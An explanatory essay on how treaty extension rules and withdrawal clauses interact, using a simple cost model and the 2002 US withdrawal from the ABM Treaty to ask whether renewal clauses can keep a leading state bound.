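# Extension rules and withdrawal rights: can a renewal clause hold a leading state in a treaty?

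## How treaties end: terms, extensions, withdrawal and notice

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Its parties must perform it in good faith for as long as it is in force (*pacta sunt servanda*). A few clauses near the end of the text determine how long that is. Negotiators often fix a term, the period for which the treaty will run, and add an extension rule, which settles who must agree, and how, for the treaty to continue past its term. Often they also give each party a withdrawal right, which lets it leave without the others' consent. It is not obvious what an extension rule can achieve while parties keep the right to withdraw. The doubt is greatest for the leading state, the party with the greatest capability in the field the treaty restricts, because it usually gives up the most by staying in.

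A state can lawfully be released from a treaty in three main ways. The treaty can lapse when its term runs out without an extension. The state can withdraw (lawyers also say "denounce") by giving notice and waiting out a notice period, the time between the announcement and the legal release. All the parties can also agree at any time to end the treaty or release one of them. Withdrawal ends a treaty between two states, but a treaty with more parties normally continues among those that remain.

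A state can also leave a treaty on other grounds, such as a serious breach by another party or a fundamental change of circumstances. The conditions are strict and open to dispute, so a state that has a withdrawal clause has little reason to argue about them.

### The default rules

Most of the law on how treaties end comes from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 treaty that entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties on the United Nations register. The United States signed the convention but has never ratified it, so the rules matter to it mainly as custom, the unwritten law that states accept as binding.

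States can write almost any exit terms they want, and the convention's rules cover what they leave out. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave, either "in conformity with the provisions of the treaty" or at any time by consent of all the parties. Lapse and withdrawal both fall under the first heading. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that a state that stops performing without meeting the treaty's exit conditions remains a party and may be in breach.

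Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on termination or withdrawal. A state is presumed to have no right to withdraw from such a treaty unilaterally, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

The word "nature" is vague because the drafters disagreed. In 1957 Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, reporting to the UN's International Law Commission, proposed that a treaty with no provision for ending or leaving it should last until all its parties agreed to end it, with exceptions that included alliances and commercial treaties. Six years later Sir Humphrey Waldock proposed sorting treaties by type. States could leave treaties on trade, alliances and technical cooperation, while treaties on disarmament, peace and boundaries would continue indefinitely. The commission split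 over this typology, and Article 56 was the compromise. If Waldock was right about disarmament, an arms agreement with no exit clause could bind its parties more tightly than one with a carefully drafted clause. Scholars still disagree about which treaties imply a right to leave and whether Article 56 is customary international law.

North Korea faced the presumption in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could withdraw. The UN Secretary-General reached the same result under Article 54, reasoning that withdrawal would need every other party's consent, and Denmark wrote that it did not consent. In 2000 North Korea acted as a party by submitting an overdue report under the covenant.

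The wider record gives the rule less support than that case does. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, cites Indonesia, which quit the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies, which quit the World Health Organization in the 1950s, all without an exit clause to rely on. They returned within a few years and accepted the polite fiction that they had only paused their participation. These cases suggest that the lack of an exit clause affects how states later describe a departure more than whether they leave. But the cases include only states that left, and nobody can list the states that stayed because the rule deterred them.

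Article 56 applies only when a treaty is silent about both termination and withdrawal. If a treaty has an end date but no withdrawal clause, Helfer notes, no party can denounce it before that date. If the other parties could extend such a treaty over one party's objection, the extension would bind that party, which would have no ordinary way to leave on its own. Outright bans on withdrawal seem to be almost non-existent. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knew of no international instrument that expressly prohibits it. The nearest thing is probably the 1934 treaty under which the United States leases Guantanamo Bay from Cuba. The lease continues until both states agree to change it or the United States abandons the base, so Cuba, the weaker party, cannot end it alone.

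### What notice does

Under Article 70 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the end of a treaty releases the parties from further performance but does not affect the rights and obligations they have already accrued. A state that withdraws from a multilateral treaty is released on the day its withdrawal takes effect. Until then it must keep performing in full, and it remains responsible for any breach during the notice period even after it has left. Helfer sees this as a deterrent, because a state cannot lawfully announce its withdrawal and do what the treaty forbids the next day.

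The most common notice periods are twelve months and six months. Two of the nuclear treaties discussed below require three months' notice, which is short for such important commitments.

Article 68 lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect, so the parties can bargain during the notice period. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, then revoked it in March 2017 after a challenge in its own courts. The Gambia also gave notice and later revoked it.

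Withdrawal clauses differ in when they let a state give notice. Some treaties allow it at any time. Others bar it for the first few years, as the Paris Agreement on climate change does, or allow it only at fixed intervals. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, on the treatment of the victims of war, if a state gives notice while it is fighting, its withdrawal does not take effect until peace has come and protected persons have been released and repatriated. States seldom have to give a reason for withdrawing, though arms control treaties are the main exception. The typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs.

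### Three extension rules

The simplest extension rule requires every party to agree. The *New START Treaty*, the 2010 agreement that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term. Its extension clause reads: "If the Parties decide to extend this Treaty, it will be extended", for no more than five years. Either party could propose an extension, and both then had to consider it jointly, but neither had to agree. If either did nothing, the treaty would lapse.

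A majority-vote rule protects a party that wants the treaty to end much less. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, opened for signature in 1968, required a conference 25 years after its entry into force to decide, by "a majority of the Parties to the Treaty", whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed terms. A state in the minority would remain bound for the new term, which might be indefinite, and could leave only by using its right to withdraw.

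Under automatic rollover, the treaty continues unless a party objects by a set date. The University of Oregon's database of environmental agreements reproduces a clause with an initial term of 35 years, after which the agreement runs for "successive periods of five years unless a Contracting State terminates it". A state that objects must give written notice at least three years before the current period expires, so a government that wants to leave at year 35 must object by year 32. If it misses that deadline by a week, its next exit under this clause is at year 40, almost eight years away. A separate right to withdraw on a year's notice would make the missed deadline nearly harmless.

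Some rollover clauses are less demanding. In an environmental agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972, the deadline for notice of termination is only six months before expiry, according to the text held by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

In a treaty between two states, either party can stop an extension, whether the treaty rolls over automatically or needs everyone's agreement to continue. If neither party acts, a treaty that rolls over continues and one that needs agreement ends, so a party that wants to leave a rollover treaty has to object on the record and in good time. Only a majority vote can extend a treaty past its term against a party's will.

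### The supreme-interests clause

Arms control treaties usually have their own formula for withdrawal. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of those events. New START used almost the same wording and also required three months' notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 used the formula too but required six months' notice. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and how much harm this did is still disputed.

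The words "if it decides" leave this test almost entirely to the withdrawing state, though it sounds demanding. The legal scholar Abram Chayes asked in 1972 who judges whether events are extraordinary, relate to the treaty and endanger supreme interests. In the passage that Helfer quotes, all three questions are "referred exclusively to the unilateral decision of the withdrawing party". Neither the NPT's clause nor New START's gives the other parties a vote on the reasons or names a court that could reject them. Most lawyers therefore call the clause self-judging.

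*Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, argues that the clause must have limits consistent with general international law. It relies on the jurist Egon Schwelb, who doubted that the parties could have meant to abandon *pacta sunt servanda*. Schwelb granted that each state interprets the clause for itself, but insisted that "[t]he decision must nevertheless be made in good faith."

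This seems right as a statement of the law, since states must perform every treaty in force in good faith. That duty would bar a state from inventing extraordinary events to justify withdrawal. But a leading state that wants to leave will rarely need to invent them, because it can sincerely call almost any new rival weapon or change in the balance of forces extraordinary. Even if its notice were plainly dishonest, the other parties would have a legal argument but no obvious forum in which to win it. The required statement of reasons probably has more effect politically, because allies and voters can read it and decide whether they believe it.

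### How common these clauses are

The best figures on exit clauses come from random samples of the UN Treaty Series, the published collection of agreements that states register with the United Nations. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined 142 agreements and found an exit clause in 60 per cent of them, including nearly all the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements. Most of the sample was bilateral, which may have affected the result. An older survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 put the share at almost 90 per cent.

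Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of a later sample of 234 agreements. Only 13 agreements, around 6 per cent, had neither a withdrawal provision nor a limited duration nor an escape clause (a clause that excuses a party from some of its obligations in hard times). Negotiators who left out a withdrawal provision therefore generally provided some other relief, so its absence is weak evidence that they meant to bind their states for good.

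Fixed terms are about as widespread. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that roughly two thirds of 146 treaties had a finite duration, ranging from nearly 80 per cent of economic agreements to 44 per cent of human rights agreements. The proposed explanation is that fixed terms serve as insurance, since governments cannot know whether a bargain will still suit them in fifteen years, and some would not sign without an end date. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos observes that this fits poorly with a standard view in international relations, that states make their promises credible by tying their own hands.

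A withdrawal right also works as insurance. Helfer argues that easy exit encourages more states to join and lets them promise more, but gives each party less reason to invest in an arrangement that its partners may abandon.

States do use their right to withdraw. Helfer's 2005 study counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from the 5,416 multilateral agreements on the UN's register. Helfer reports that only 191 of the agreements, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a member this way, which works out at about eight withdrawals each. The count excludes treaties that lapsed when their terms ran out, as well as bilateral treaties, the form that most nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow has taken. Helfer remarked in 2012 that hardly anyone had studied how often states let treaties terminate, so there is no good base rate for what a leading state does when a term runs out, and the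 evidence has to come from individual cases.

Helfer notes that many bilateral treaties both expire after a set term unless the parties extend them, expressly or tacitly, and allow termination on notice. Anthony Aust, a British authority on treaty practice, observed that such provisions let the parties "keep their options open". In New START, the two provisions were in consecutive paragraphs of Article XIV. A government that wanted to leave in the treaty's eighth year could have declared its supreme interests in jeopardy and left three months later, or waited two years and declined to extend the treaty.

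## The argument: what an extension rule adds to a withdrawal right

Those two ways of leaving New START would have had different consequences for the state that left. A government that withdraws from an arms control treaty has to announce its decision and give reasons, and everyone knows which state ended the arrangement. It can let the treaty lapse just by not agreeing to anything new. Let W be everything a state loses by withdrawing and L everything it loses by letting the treaty lapse, including retaliation, lost trust and trouble at home. W is usually larger than L, but it need not be.

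Now let B be the value to a state of being free of the treaty during the period for which it might be extended. A state that can block the extension lets the treaty lapse if B is greater than L. If the other parties can extend the treaty over its objection, the state can no longer let it lapse. It must then withdraw or stay, and it withdraws only if B is greater than W.

A power to extend the treaty over dissent therefore changes the outcome only for states whose B lies between L and W. A state with a lower B is content for the treaty to continue. A determined state, whose B is greater than W, leaves anyway. The extension delays its exit by at most the notice period, and only if it could not give notice before the vote.

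This model does not come from the treaty literature. It is a simple device for comparing clauses, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

### A worked example

Suppose the parties can extend a treaty by 60 months and withdrawal takes six months' notice. Let W be 30 and L be 5, in arbitrary units, and let each month of freedom be worth b to a state considering leaving. If the state can block the extension, it gains 60 months of freedom. If it waits for the others to outvote it and only then gives notice, it gains 54 months.

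| b | If the state can block the extension (60b against L = 5) | If the others can outvote it (54b against W = 30) | What the majority vote changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60: it lets the treaty lapse | 54: it withdraws | It stays bound for six more months |
| 0.4 | 24: it lets the treaty lapse | 21.6: it stays | It stays bound for all 60 months |
| 0.05 | 3: it agrees to extend | 2.7: it stays | Nothing |

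The majority vote holds any state with b between about 0.08 and 0.56. The band is this wide only because the example sets W at six times L. With L at 25, the band would start at about 0.42, and the state with b = 0.4 would have agreed to the extension anyway. If L equalled W, the choice of extension rule would hardly matter to a state that wanted to leave.

A state can avoid even the six months by giving notice six months before the term ends. It is then free on the day the old term runs out, whatever the vote. Because a state may revoke its notice before it takes effect, it can do so if the others decide to let the treaty lapse. This precaution would annoy the other parties, and the state would probably incur some of W even if it later revoked the notice.

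The length of the extension matters too, because B grows with every month added and W need not. Over a 120-month extension, the state with b = 0.4 would gain 114 months of freedom by giving notice after the vote. Those months are worth 45.6 to it, so it would withdraw. Governments that press for the longest possible extension may therefore lose a party that a shorter one would have kept. (A far-sighted state would add up a string of five-year extensions and reach the same answer, but few governments plan on being in office that long.)

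### Leaving early or waiting for the end

A state with a right to withdraw can leave before the term ends. Suppose 24 months remain and the state can block any extension. If it gives notice now, it gains 18 months of freedom before the term would have ended, plus the 60 months after, but loses W. If it waits, it gains only the 60 months and loses L. If each month of freedom is worth b, the state therefore withdraws early when 18b exceeds W minus L, which here means when b is above about 1.4.

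The state with b = 1 waits, even though it values freedom far more than everything it would lose by withdrawing today, because in two years it can leave and lose much less. A state's intentions are therefore hard to infer from its behaviour late in a term, since a government that keeps performing its obligations may just be waiting for the exit date.

A majority-vote rule removes the reason to wait. If the same state is sure that the others will outvote it, it will incur W whenever it leaves, and each month of delay keeps it bound for another month. It therefore gives notice at once and is free 18 months before the old term would have ended, so in this case a clause meant to prolong the treaty shortens the state's membership.

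The state with b = 0.4, which the majority vote was supposed to hold, may also leave before the vote. With 24 months left, withdrawal would bring it 78 months of freedom, worth 31.2, at a cost of 30, so it would narrowly prefer to leave. With 20 months left, it would stay. The majority vote therefore holds this state only if the state does not foresee the extension too far ahead. This result depends on the exact numbers, but the general pattern does not: the earlier a reluctant state can predict the vote, the more it gains by leaving beforehand.

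The gap between W and L also affects bargaining. The state with b = 0.4 cannot credibly threaten to withdraw at the end of the term, because it would lose 30 to gain 24, but it can credibly threaten to let the treaty lapse. If every party must agree to an extension, this state can use the expiry date to demand better terms, which it could not do with its withdrawal right alone.

Governments may not often leave treaties just to renegotiate them. Huikuri (2024), in *Terminating to Renegotiate*, found that leaving investment treaties had led to some new negotiations, but that dissatisfied governments were unlikely to leave for that purpose alone.

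### What the two costs consist of

The best statistical evidence on W comes from Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023), which studies how leaving a treaty affects a state's other treaty relations. Schmidt counted 572 unilateral exits from 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, a smaller set of treaties than Helfer's, and analysed the 222 cases in which the exiting state was the first to leave. The remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with that state over the next seven years. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. The reduction was larger for exits that attracted more public attention, and exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

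A fall of 8 per cent is noticeable but hardly ruinous, and a leading state with a strong reason to leave an arms treaty might well accept it. The size of the fall is less informative than the fact that outsiders did not react, as they should have if withdrawal simply gave a state a bad name. Schmidt argues that the damage comes from direct experience of a broken commitment, and supports this with France's withdrawal in 1966 from NATO's agreement on the status of forces. The other members knew what France intended, yet they reacted angrily and tried to punish it. Their reaction casts doubt on the assumption that a lapse does little damage when everybody can see it coming.

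Part of W is domestic. Levin and Kobayashi (2022), in *The art of uncommitment*, ran two survey experiments with representative samples of the US public about a president who ends an alliance by the legally prescribed means. The president still lost support. The loss was larger and lasted longer when respondents saw the ally as loyal and similar to the United States, or when most experts opposed the decision. The other party to an arms treaty is usually a rival, so this part of W is probably smaller for arms treaties.

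For a powerful state, W can even be negative. Helfer describes how the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in the 1990s and joined the new World Trade Organization (WTO). Developing countries then had to accept a package of obligations that favoured American and European interests, or lose the benefits of the old agreement. Leaving got the United States and the European Communities a better bargain, so no extension rule would have deterred them.

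Nobody seems to have measured L in the same way. Schmidt's data cover exits that left other states bound, so they leave out treaties that expired for everyone. One small case suggests that the gap between L and W can be narrow. In September 2012 South Africa told Belgium and Luxembourg that it would not renew their investment treaty, which was due to expire the following March. *International Investment Policymaking in Transition* (2013), a paper from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, calls this a decision not to renew but also lists South Africa among the countries that had denounced investment treaties. If other governments and investors also see no difference between non-renewal and denunciation, L is close to W.

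### Three extension rules and three withdrawal rights

The table below pairs each of the three extension rules with a free right to withdraw on notice, a supreme-interests clause, and no right to withdraw. A treaty holds a state if the state stays bound past the treaty's term against its wishes. A party pushes another out if it ends a treaty that the other wants to keep.

| Extension rule | Free withdrawal on notice | Supreme-interests clause | No withdrawal right |
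|---|---|---|---|
| Every party must agree | Holds nobody past the term. Any party can push out the rest by refusing. | The same. | Binds everyone until the term ends and nobody afterwards. Any party can push out the rest at that date. |
| Majority vote | Holds dissenters whose B lies between L and W. A majority can push out a minority by declining to extend. | The same, with a somewhat higher W because the state must give reasons. | Holds every dissenter that is unwilling to break the treaty. A majority can push out a minority. |
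| Automatic rollover | Holds nobody who objects in time. After a missed deadline, holds states whose B is below W. An objector can push out the rest if its objection ends the treaty. | The same, with a somewhat higher W after a missed deadline. | Holds a state that missed the deadline until the next one. An objector can push out the rest if its objection ends the treaty. |

The first two columns are nearly identical because the withdrawing state itself decides whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy. Only the terms in the last column can hold a determined state for a whole extension, and even then the state could stop complying and accept the consequences of a breach. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim 2024) points out that foreign investors can still bring claims for compensation after a state unlawfully exits an investment treaty. Arms treaties rarely give anyone a comparable claim.

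Some investment treaties could also lock in a state that misses a rollover deadline. Of the 2,519 that Huikuri and Shim classified, 35 per cent allow exit only within a set window and otherwise renew automatically. Another 49 per cent allow exit at any time after an initial term, and 3 per cent allow it at any time. UNCTAD had earlier put the share that allow exit at any time after the initial term at about 80 per cent, so the number of treaties that restrict exit to a window is uncertain.

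Where a renewal clause does hold a state in a treaty, it holds governments that overlook the deadline for leaving or take office after it has passed. A government that badly wants to leave can plan for the deadline. South Africa did roughly this in 2012, when it said that it would also end its treaties with other European countries, because most would soon renew for ten years or more unless it ended them.

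Most investment treaties also have a survival clause, which affects B instead of W. It keeps the treaty's protections in force for existing investments after one party leaves, typically for 10 or 15 years. The leaving state faces the drawbacks of withdrawal immediately but gains much of its freedom a decade later. This discourages exit more than any of the extension rules in the table, though it is hard to see how a state could keep to, say, a limit on missiles for 15 years after leaving the treaty that set it.

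If every party must agree to an extension, the rule cannot hold a dissenter, because the dissenter can refuse. It also lets any other party end a treaty that the leading state wants to keep. In a treaty between two states, the weaker party could always end the arrangement by withdrawing, which incurs W. When an extension needs its agreement, it can end the treaty by refusing, which incurs L instead. The rule protects powerful states from being outvoted, and it protects their partners just as well.

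The effect is larger when a treaty has more parties, because one refusal can end it for all of them. Withdrawal usually leaves an arrangement in place. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals generally do not end international organizations. When an economically powerful state leaves, the organization seems more likely to survive, often because it reforms or the state returns. A founding member's exit puts the organization at greater risk.

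An extension rule mostly changes which government has to act, and by when. If everyone must agree to an extension, a state that wants to leave can let talks drag on, and each side can blame the other when the treaty expires. If the treaty renews automatically unless a party objects, that state has to object in writing, which makes the blame easier to assign. If a majority can extend the treaty, it has to withdraw from a treaty that most of the parties have just chosen to continue. A determined state can leave under all three rules, but leaving after a majority vote will do it more political damage and may happen at a different time.

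### Objections to the argument

The model treats W as fixed, but it may not be. A government that publicly agreed to five more years in the spring will look worse if it withdraws in the autumn than one that inherited the treaty from its predecessors. Extension might therefore make the treaty more binding by renewing the promise.

This argument has some force, but it is weakest for a state that voted against the extension, because that state made no new promise and can say so when it leaves. The effect would also have to be large. In the worked example, W would have to rise from 30 to 54 for the state with b = 1 to stay.

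The evidence from public opinion is also discouraging. The political scientist Chaudoin ran a survey experiment on trade agreements and found that people who already had a view on trade, for or against, reacted little to learning that their leader had broken one, and only people with no opinion on trade cared. Recent consent to an extension is probably most effective at keeping a state in a treaty if the state was happy to extend and changed its mind soon afterwards. It may also keep in a reluctant state that joins a consensus to avoid losing a vote, because that state can no longer say it never agreed.

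Another objection is that a fixed date gives domestic opponents of leaving time to prepare. Because they know when the decision will come, they can hold hearings, enlist retired generals and make a lapse embarrassing, all of which raises L in the model.

This probably happens, and it helps most with governments that do not care very much. If a campaign tripled L from 5 to 15, the state with b = 0.4 would still let the treaty lapse, since 24 is greater than 15. Opponents of the treaty can also plan around the deadline, and leaving can be popular. While campaigning for Ecuador's presidency, Rafael Correa promised to leave all the country's investment treaties. According to Huikuri and Shim, the campaign and the first steps to withdraw won him a super-majority in parliament. Huikuri concludes more generally that exit becomes attractive when gains at home offset the damage to a state's reputation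 abroad. According to Arias in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*, announcing a withdrawal works mainly as a cue to the leader's own supporters, who may be the only voters the leader is worried about.

The objection from changes of government is harder to answer, because a state's preferences can change with its leader. Suppose that a leader with b = 1 expects to lose an election in 24 months to a party that would rejoin the treaty immediately. If the other parties have just extended the treaty over this leader's objection, withdrawing would bring only 18 months of freedom at a cost of 30, so the leader stays. If the leader could have blocked the extension, the treaty would have lapsed. The majority vote therefore keeps this state in the treaty, contrary to the simple version of the model.

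That exception is real but narrow, because it requires a treaty that the next government can easily rejoin. In a two-party arms treaty, the former partner would have to agree to a new text, perhaps after both sides had started to build what the old one prohibited. Moreover, most of the delay long enough to outlast a leader's time in office comes from long notice periods and bars on early withdrawal, which negotiators can write into a treaty whatever extension rule it has, if any.

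Elections can also work against the treaty. If every party must agree to an extension, a single hostile government in office on the expiry date can, by doing nothing, end a treaty that its predecessor and successor both support. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model negotiations in which one government may lose office and its successor may reopen the deal. They find that the threat of replacement sometimes makes agreement easier and sometimes makes the talks fail.

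### Which states want exit to be expensive

The argument so far takes W as given, but negotiators partly choose it when they write the clauses. Meyer (2010) examines how they choose when power is shifting. A state that expects to grow stronger could later use its strength to leave or to demand better terms. It will therefore resist clauses that make leaving harder, or ask for a larger share of the gains in return for accepting them. The clauses Meyer considers include withdrawal rights and fixed terms, both of which make leaving easier.

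The worked example gives a rough value for this. Suppose a state's b is 0.05 today but will be 0.4 when the term ends. If it can block the extension, it will gain 24 from freedom and lose 5 from the lapse, a net gain of 19. If a majority can extend over its objection, it will stay and gain nothing. During negotiations, it should therefore ask for up to 19 in exchange for accepting a majority vote, less a discount because the gain is uncertain and some way off.

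Meyer uses this argument to explain why weak agreements often become more constraining, and why multilateral agreements are more likely than bilateral ones to be easy to leave. The second pattern plausibly arises because a larger group is more likely to include at least one state with high hopes.

A leading state that expects another to overtake it has the opposite interest. It expects its bargaining position to weaken, so it should want today's terms to last and exit to be difficult. The negotiations for the 1962 International Coffee Agreement fit this well. Brazil and Colombia, the established exporters, wanted to lock in their large quotas, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted to be able to revise them. They compromised on a limited term with renegotiation at the end.

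In investment treaties, by contrast, the fear of a reversal seems to be a reason for flexibility. Huikuri and Shim argue that countries that export capital, which usually dictate the terms, want to bind the countries that receive it. But the same clauses apply to both sides, and an exporter may one day receive more investment than it sends and face lawsuits itself. A democratic exporter therefore keeps exit fairly easy, unless its partner is an autocracy it does not trust.

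The difference probably lies in what the treaty does to a state that has fallen behind. An investment treaty exposes a former capital exporter to claims, whereas an arms treaty restrains the rival that has overtaken a former leader in missiles. So a leader that expects to be overtaken should want an arms treaty to be hard to leave, and might even accept a majority vote on extension. A leader that is confident of staying ahead should want an easy withdrawal right and a veto over extension. One that cannot tell has reason to prefer a short term and a planned renegotiation. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) uses a model to recommend this design when states are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains.

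Even a leader that correctly foresees its decline will find it hard to get the clause it wants, because the rising rival has to agree to it and will ask for something in return. The clause also works only if freedom ends up being worth more than L but less than W to the rival. If the rival's b has reached 1 by the time of the vote, the rival gives notice and is free six months later.

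## The ABM Treaty: what withdrawal cost the United States

The ABM Treaty of 1972 had no expiry date and no extension rule. A party that wanted to end it without the other's agreement had to use the withdrawal clause and accept W, the full loss from withdrawing. The United States withdrew in 2002, so the case gives a rough idea of what a leading state loses when it withdraws from a treaty that would not lapse on its own.

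### What the treaty restricted

The ABM Treaty (1972) limited the two superpowers' defences against long-range missiles. Its premise was that if one built a shield, the other would build more missiles to get through it, and neither would have a reason to stop. The treaty therefore barred both from defending their whole territory. Each could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. Neither party could develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

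The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but shut down the site in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For the next 25 years, what the United States stood to gain from leaving the treaty (B in the model) depended on weapons it had not yet built.

The treaty was of "unlimited duration", with a supreme-interests clause that allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. The parties had to review it together every five years, but it needed no renewal and continued whatever they concluded. The reviews had one modest legal use under the 1974 protocol, which let each party move its defences once from one permitted area to the other but required it to announce the move during a review year.

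### How the United States left

In the late 1990s the United States began planning a national missile defence that would have exceeded the treaty's limits. The Clinton administration asked Russia to modify the treaty, and Russia refused, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002). Russian officials said that the whole framework of agreements on offensive weapons depended on the treaty.

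George W. Bush's administration wanted to end the treaty rather than amend it. It argued that the treaty was a relic of the Cold War and that the danger now came from terrorists and "rogue states". American officials spent much of 2001 trying to persuade Russia to withdraw jointly, according to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, an article for the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports such treaties. President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had been ready to change the treaty, but that the Americans would only discuss how to leave it.

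A joint exit would have suited Washington, because the treaty would have ended by consent, without anyone breaking a promise. Putin refused to share the responsibility, but he was willing to modify the treaty, which was more than Clinton had obtained. The prospect of a withdrawal had apparently improved Russia's offer, but by then the United States no longer wanted it.

On 29 November 2001 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in favour of preserving the treaty by 82 votes to 5, with 62 abstentions. On 13 December the United States gave notice of withdrawal to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In the note, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States listed the extraordinary events required for withdrawal: states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, some of them were prepared to use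 such weapons against the United States, and a number of states were developing long-range missiles. The attacks of 11 September had made this easier to argue, although the attackers had used airliners, not missiles.

Putin called the reasoning unconvincing but accepted that the treaty gave the United States a right to leave. Senator Joseph Biden thought the threats did not meet the supreme-interests test, but he conceded that this was a "nice legal argument" and doubted it could stop the president.

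The six months' notice delayed the programme very little. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and two days later the head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency attended a ground-breaking ceremony for interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, where preparatory work had begun the year before. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese 2002) points out that the treaty would have allowed the site if the Pentagon had built it strictly for testing. The agency expected withdrawal to help more by freeing it to test new sensors, work with allies and deploy a system when it was ready.

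### The challenge in court

Two days before the treaty ended, 31 members of the House of Representatives, led by Dennis Kucinich, sued the president. They argued that a president needs the agreement of two thirds of the Senate, or of a majority in both houses, to end a treaty. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but has no rule for leaving one. Senator Barry Goldwater had brought a similar case in 1979, when President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan. Goldwater won in the first court, but the Supreme Court dismissed the suit without deciding whether a president can end a treaty alone.

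The new case, *Kucinich v. Bush*, also failed. Bates dismissed it on 30 December 2002, half a year after the treaty had ended. He found that the members, now 32, had suffered no personal injury that would entitle them to sue. He also treated withdrawal as a political question that courts should leave alone as long as Congress had not asserted itself, according to the Arms Control Association (2003). The plaintiffs did not appeal. Congress as a body had shown little interest. *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*, in The Nation, records that Senator Russ Feingold tried to open a Senate debate in early June and failed.

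A legislature can do more than this to protect a treaty. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* explains that the law could affect both whether a court agrees to hear a challenge and how it rules. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) reports that the legal scholars Bradley and Goldsmith had made a similar point about an earlier bill. A law of this kind raises W for one country without changing the treaty, and it might keep a reluctant president in the treaty better than most extension rules would. Congress had passed no such law for the ABM Treaty.

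### What Russia did in return

Earlier in 2001 Putin and other Russian officials had warned that an American withdrawal could bring down more than 30 other security agreements, but Russia did not carry out this threat. In December Putin called the decision "mistaken" but told Russians that it did not endanger them, because their missiles could already get through any defence. When the withdrawal took effect, the Russian foreign minister described it as a fait accompli, and the defence minister called the American defences "virtual". America's allies said almost nothing critical in public. One European diplomat attributed their silence to resignation rather than agreement.

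Russia formally retaliated only once, on 14 June 2002, by declaring that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. That treaty, signed in 1993, would have limited each side to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The first President Bush had called these missiles "the most destabilizing strategic weapons". They invite a first strike because an attacker can destroy several warheads with one or two of its own.

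*Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) explains that the reprisal was mostly symbolic. START II had never entered into force. Russia had ratified it in 2000 on condition that the United States approve a package of agreements that included clarifications of the ABM Treaty, and the United States had not done so. Many Russian politicians disliked START II anyway. To keep level with the United States under the treaty, Russia would have had to scrap its multiple-warhead missiles and build many expensive new single-warhead ones, so renouncing it also saved Russia money.

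The withdrawal was only partly responsible for the loss of START II. If the United States had stayed in the ABM Treaty but refused to approve the package, START II would still not have taken effect. But the withdrawal ended any remaining chance of a ban on land-based multiple-warhead missiles. Free of such a ban, Russia began deploying the Yars, a multiple-warhead missile based on an earlier single-warhead design, in about 2010.

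### The Moscow Treaty

Three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, Bush and Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty. It required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012. Bush had announced the same range for American forces in November 2001, a month before giving notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

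According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the administration at first saw no need for a formal treaty and preferred to let each side cut its forces as it chose. Putin wanted a binding text, and the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control Experts Fault U.S. Withdrawal From ABM Treaty* gives this as a main reason for Russia's restraint. The Moscow Treaty can therefore be counted as part of what the United States conceded in return for Russia's restrained response to the withdrawal.

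The 2002 Moscow Treaty was a small concession, because it put into law reductions that the United States had already decided to make. Critics complained that it had no verification and did not require anyone to destroy a warhead or a missile, as the Acronym Institute noted. Its ceiling applied only from 31 December 2012, the day the treaty would expire unless both parties agreed to extend it. Either party could leave on three months' notice without citing extraordinary events. A Russian military newspaper quoted by STAR Site (2002) concluded that Moscow had been shut out, since the new treaty did not limit missile defences.

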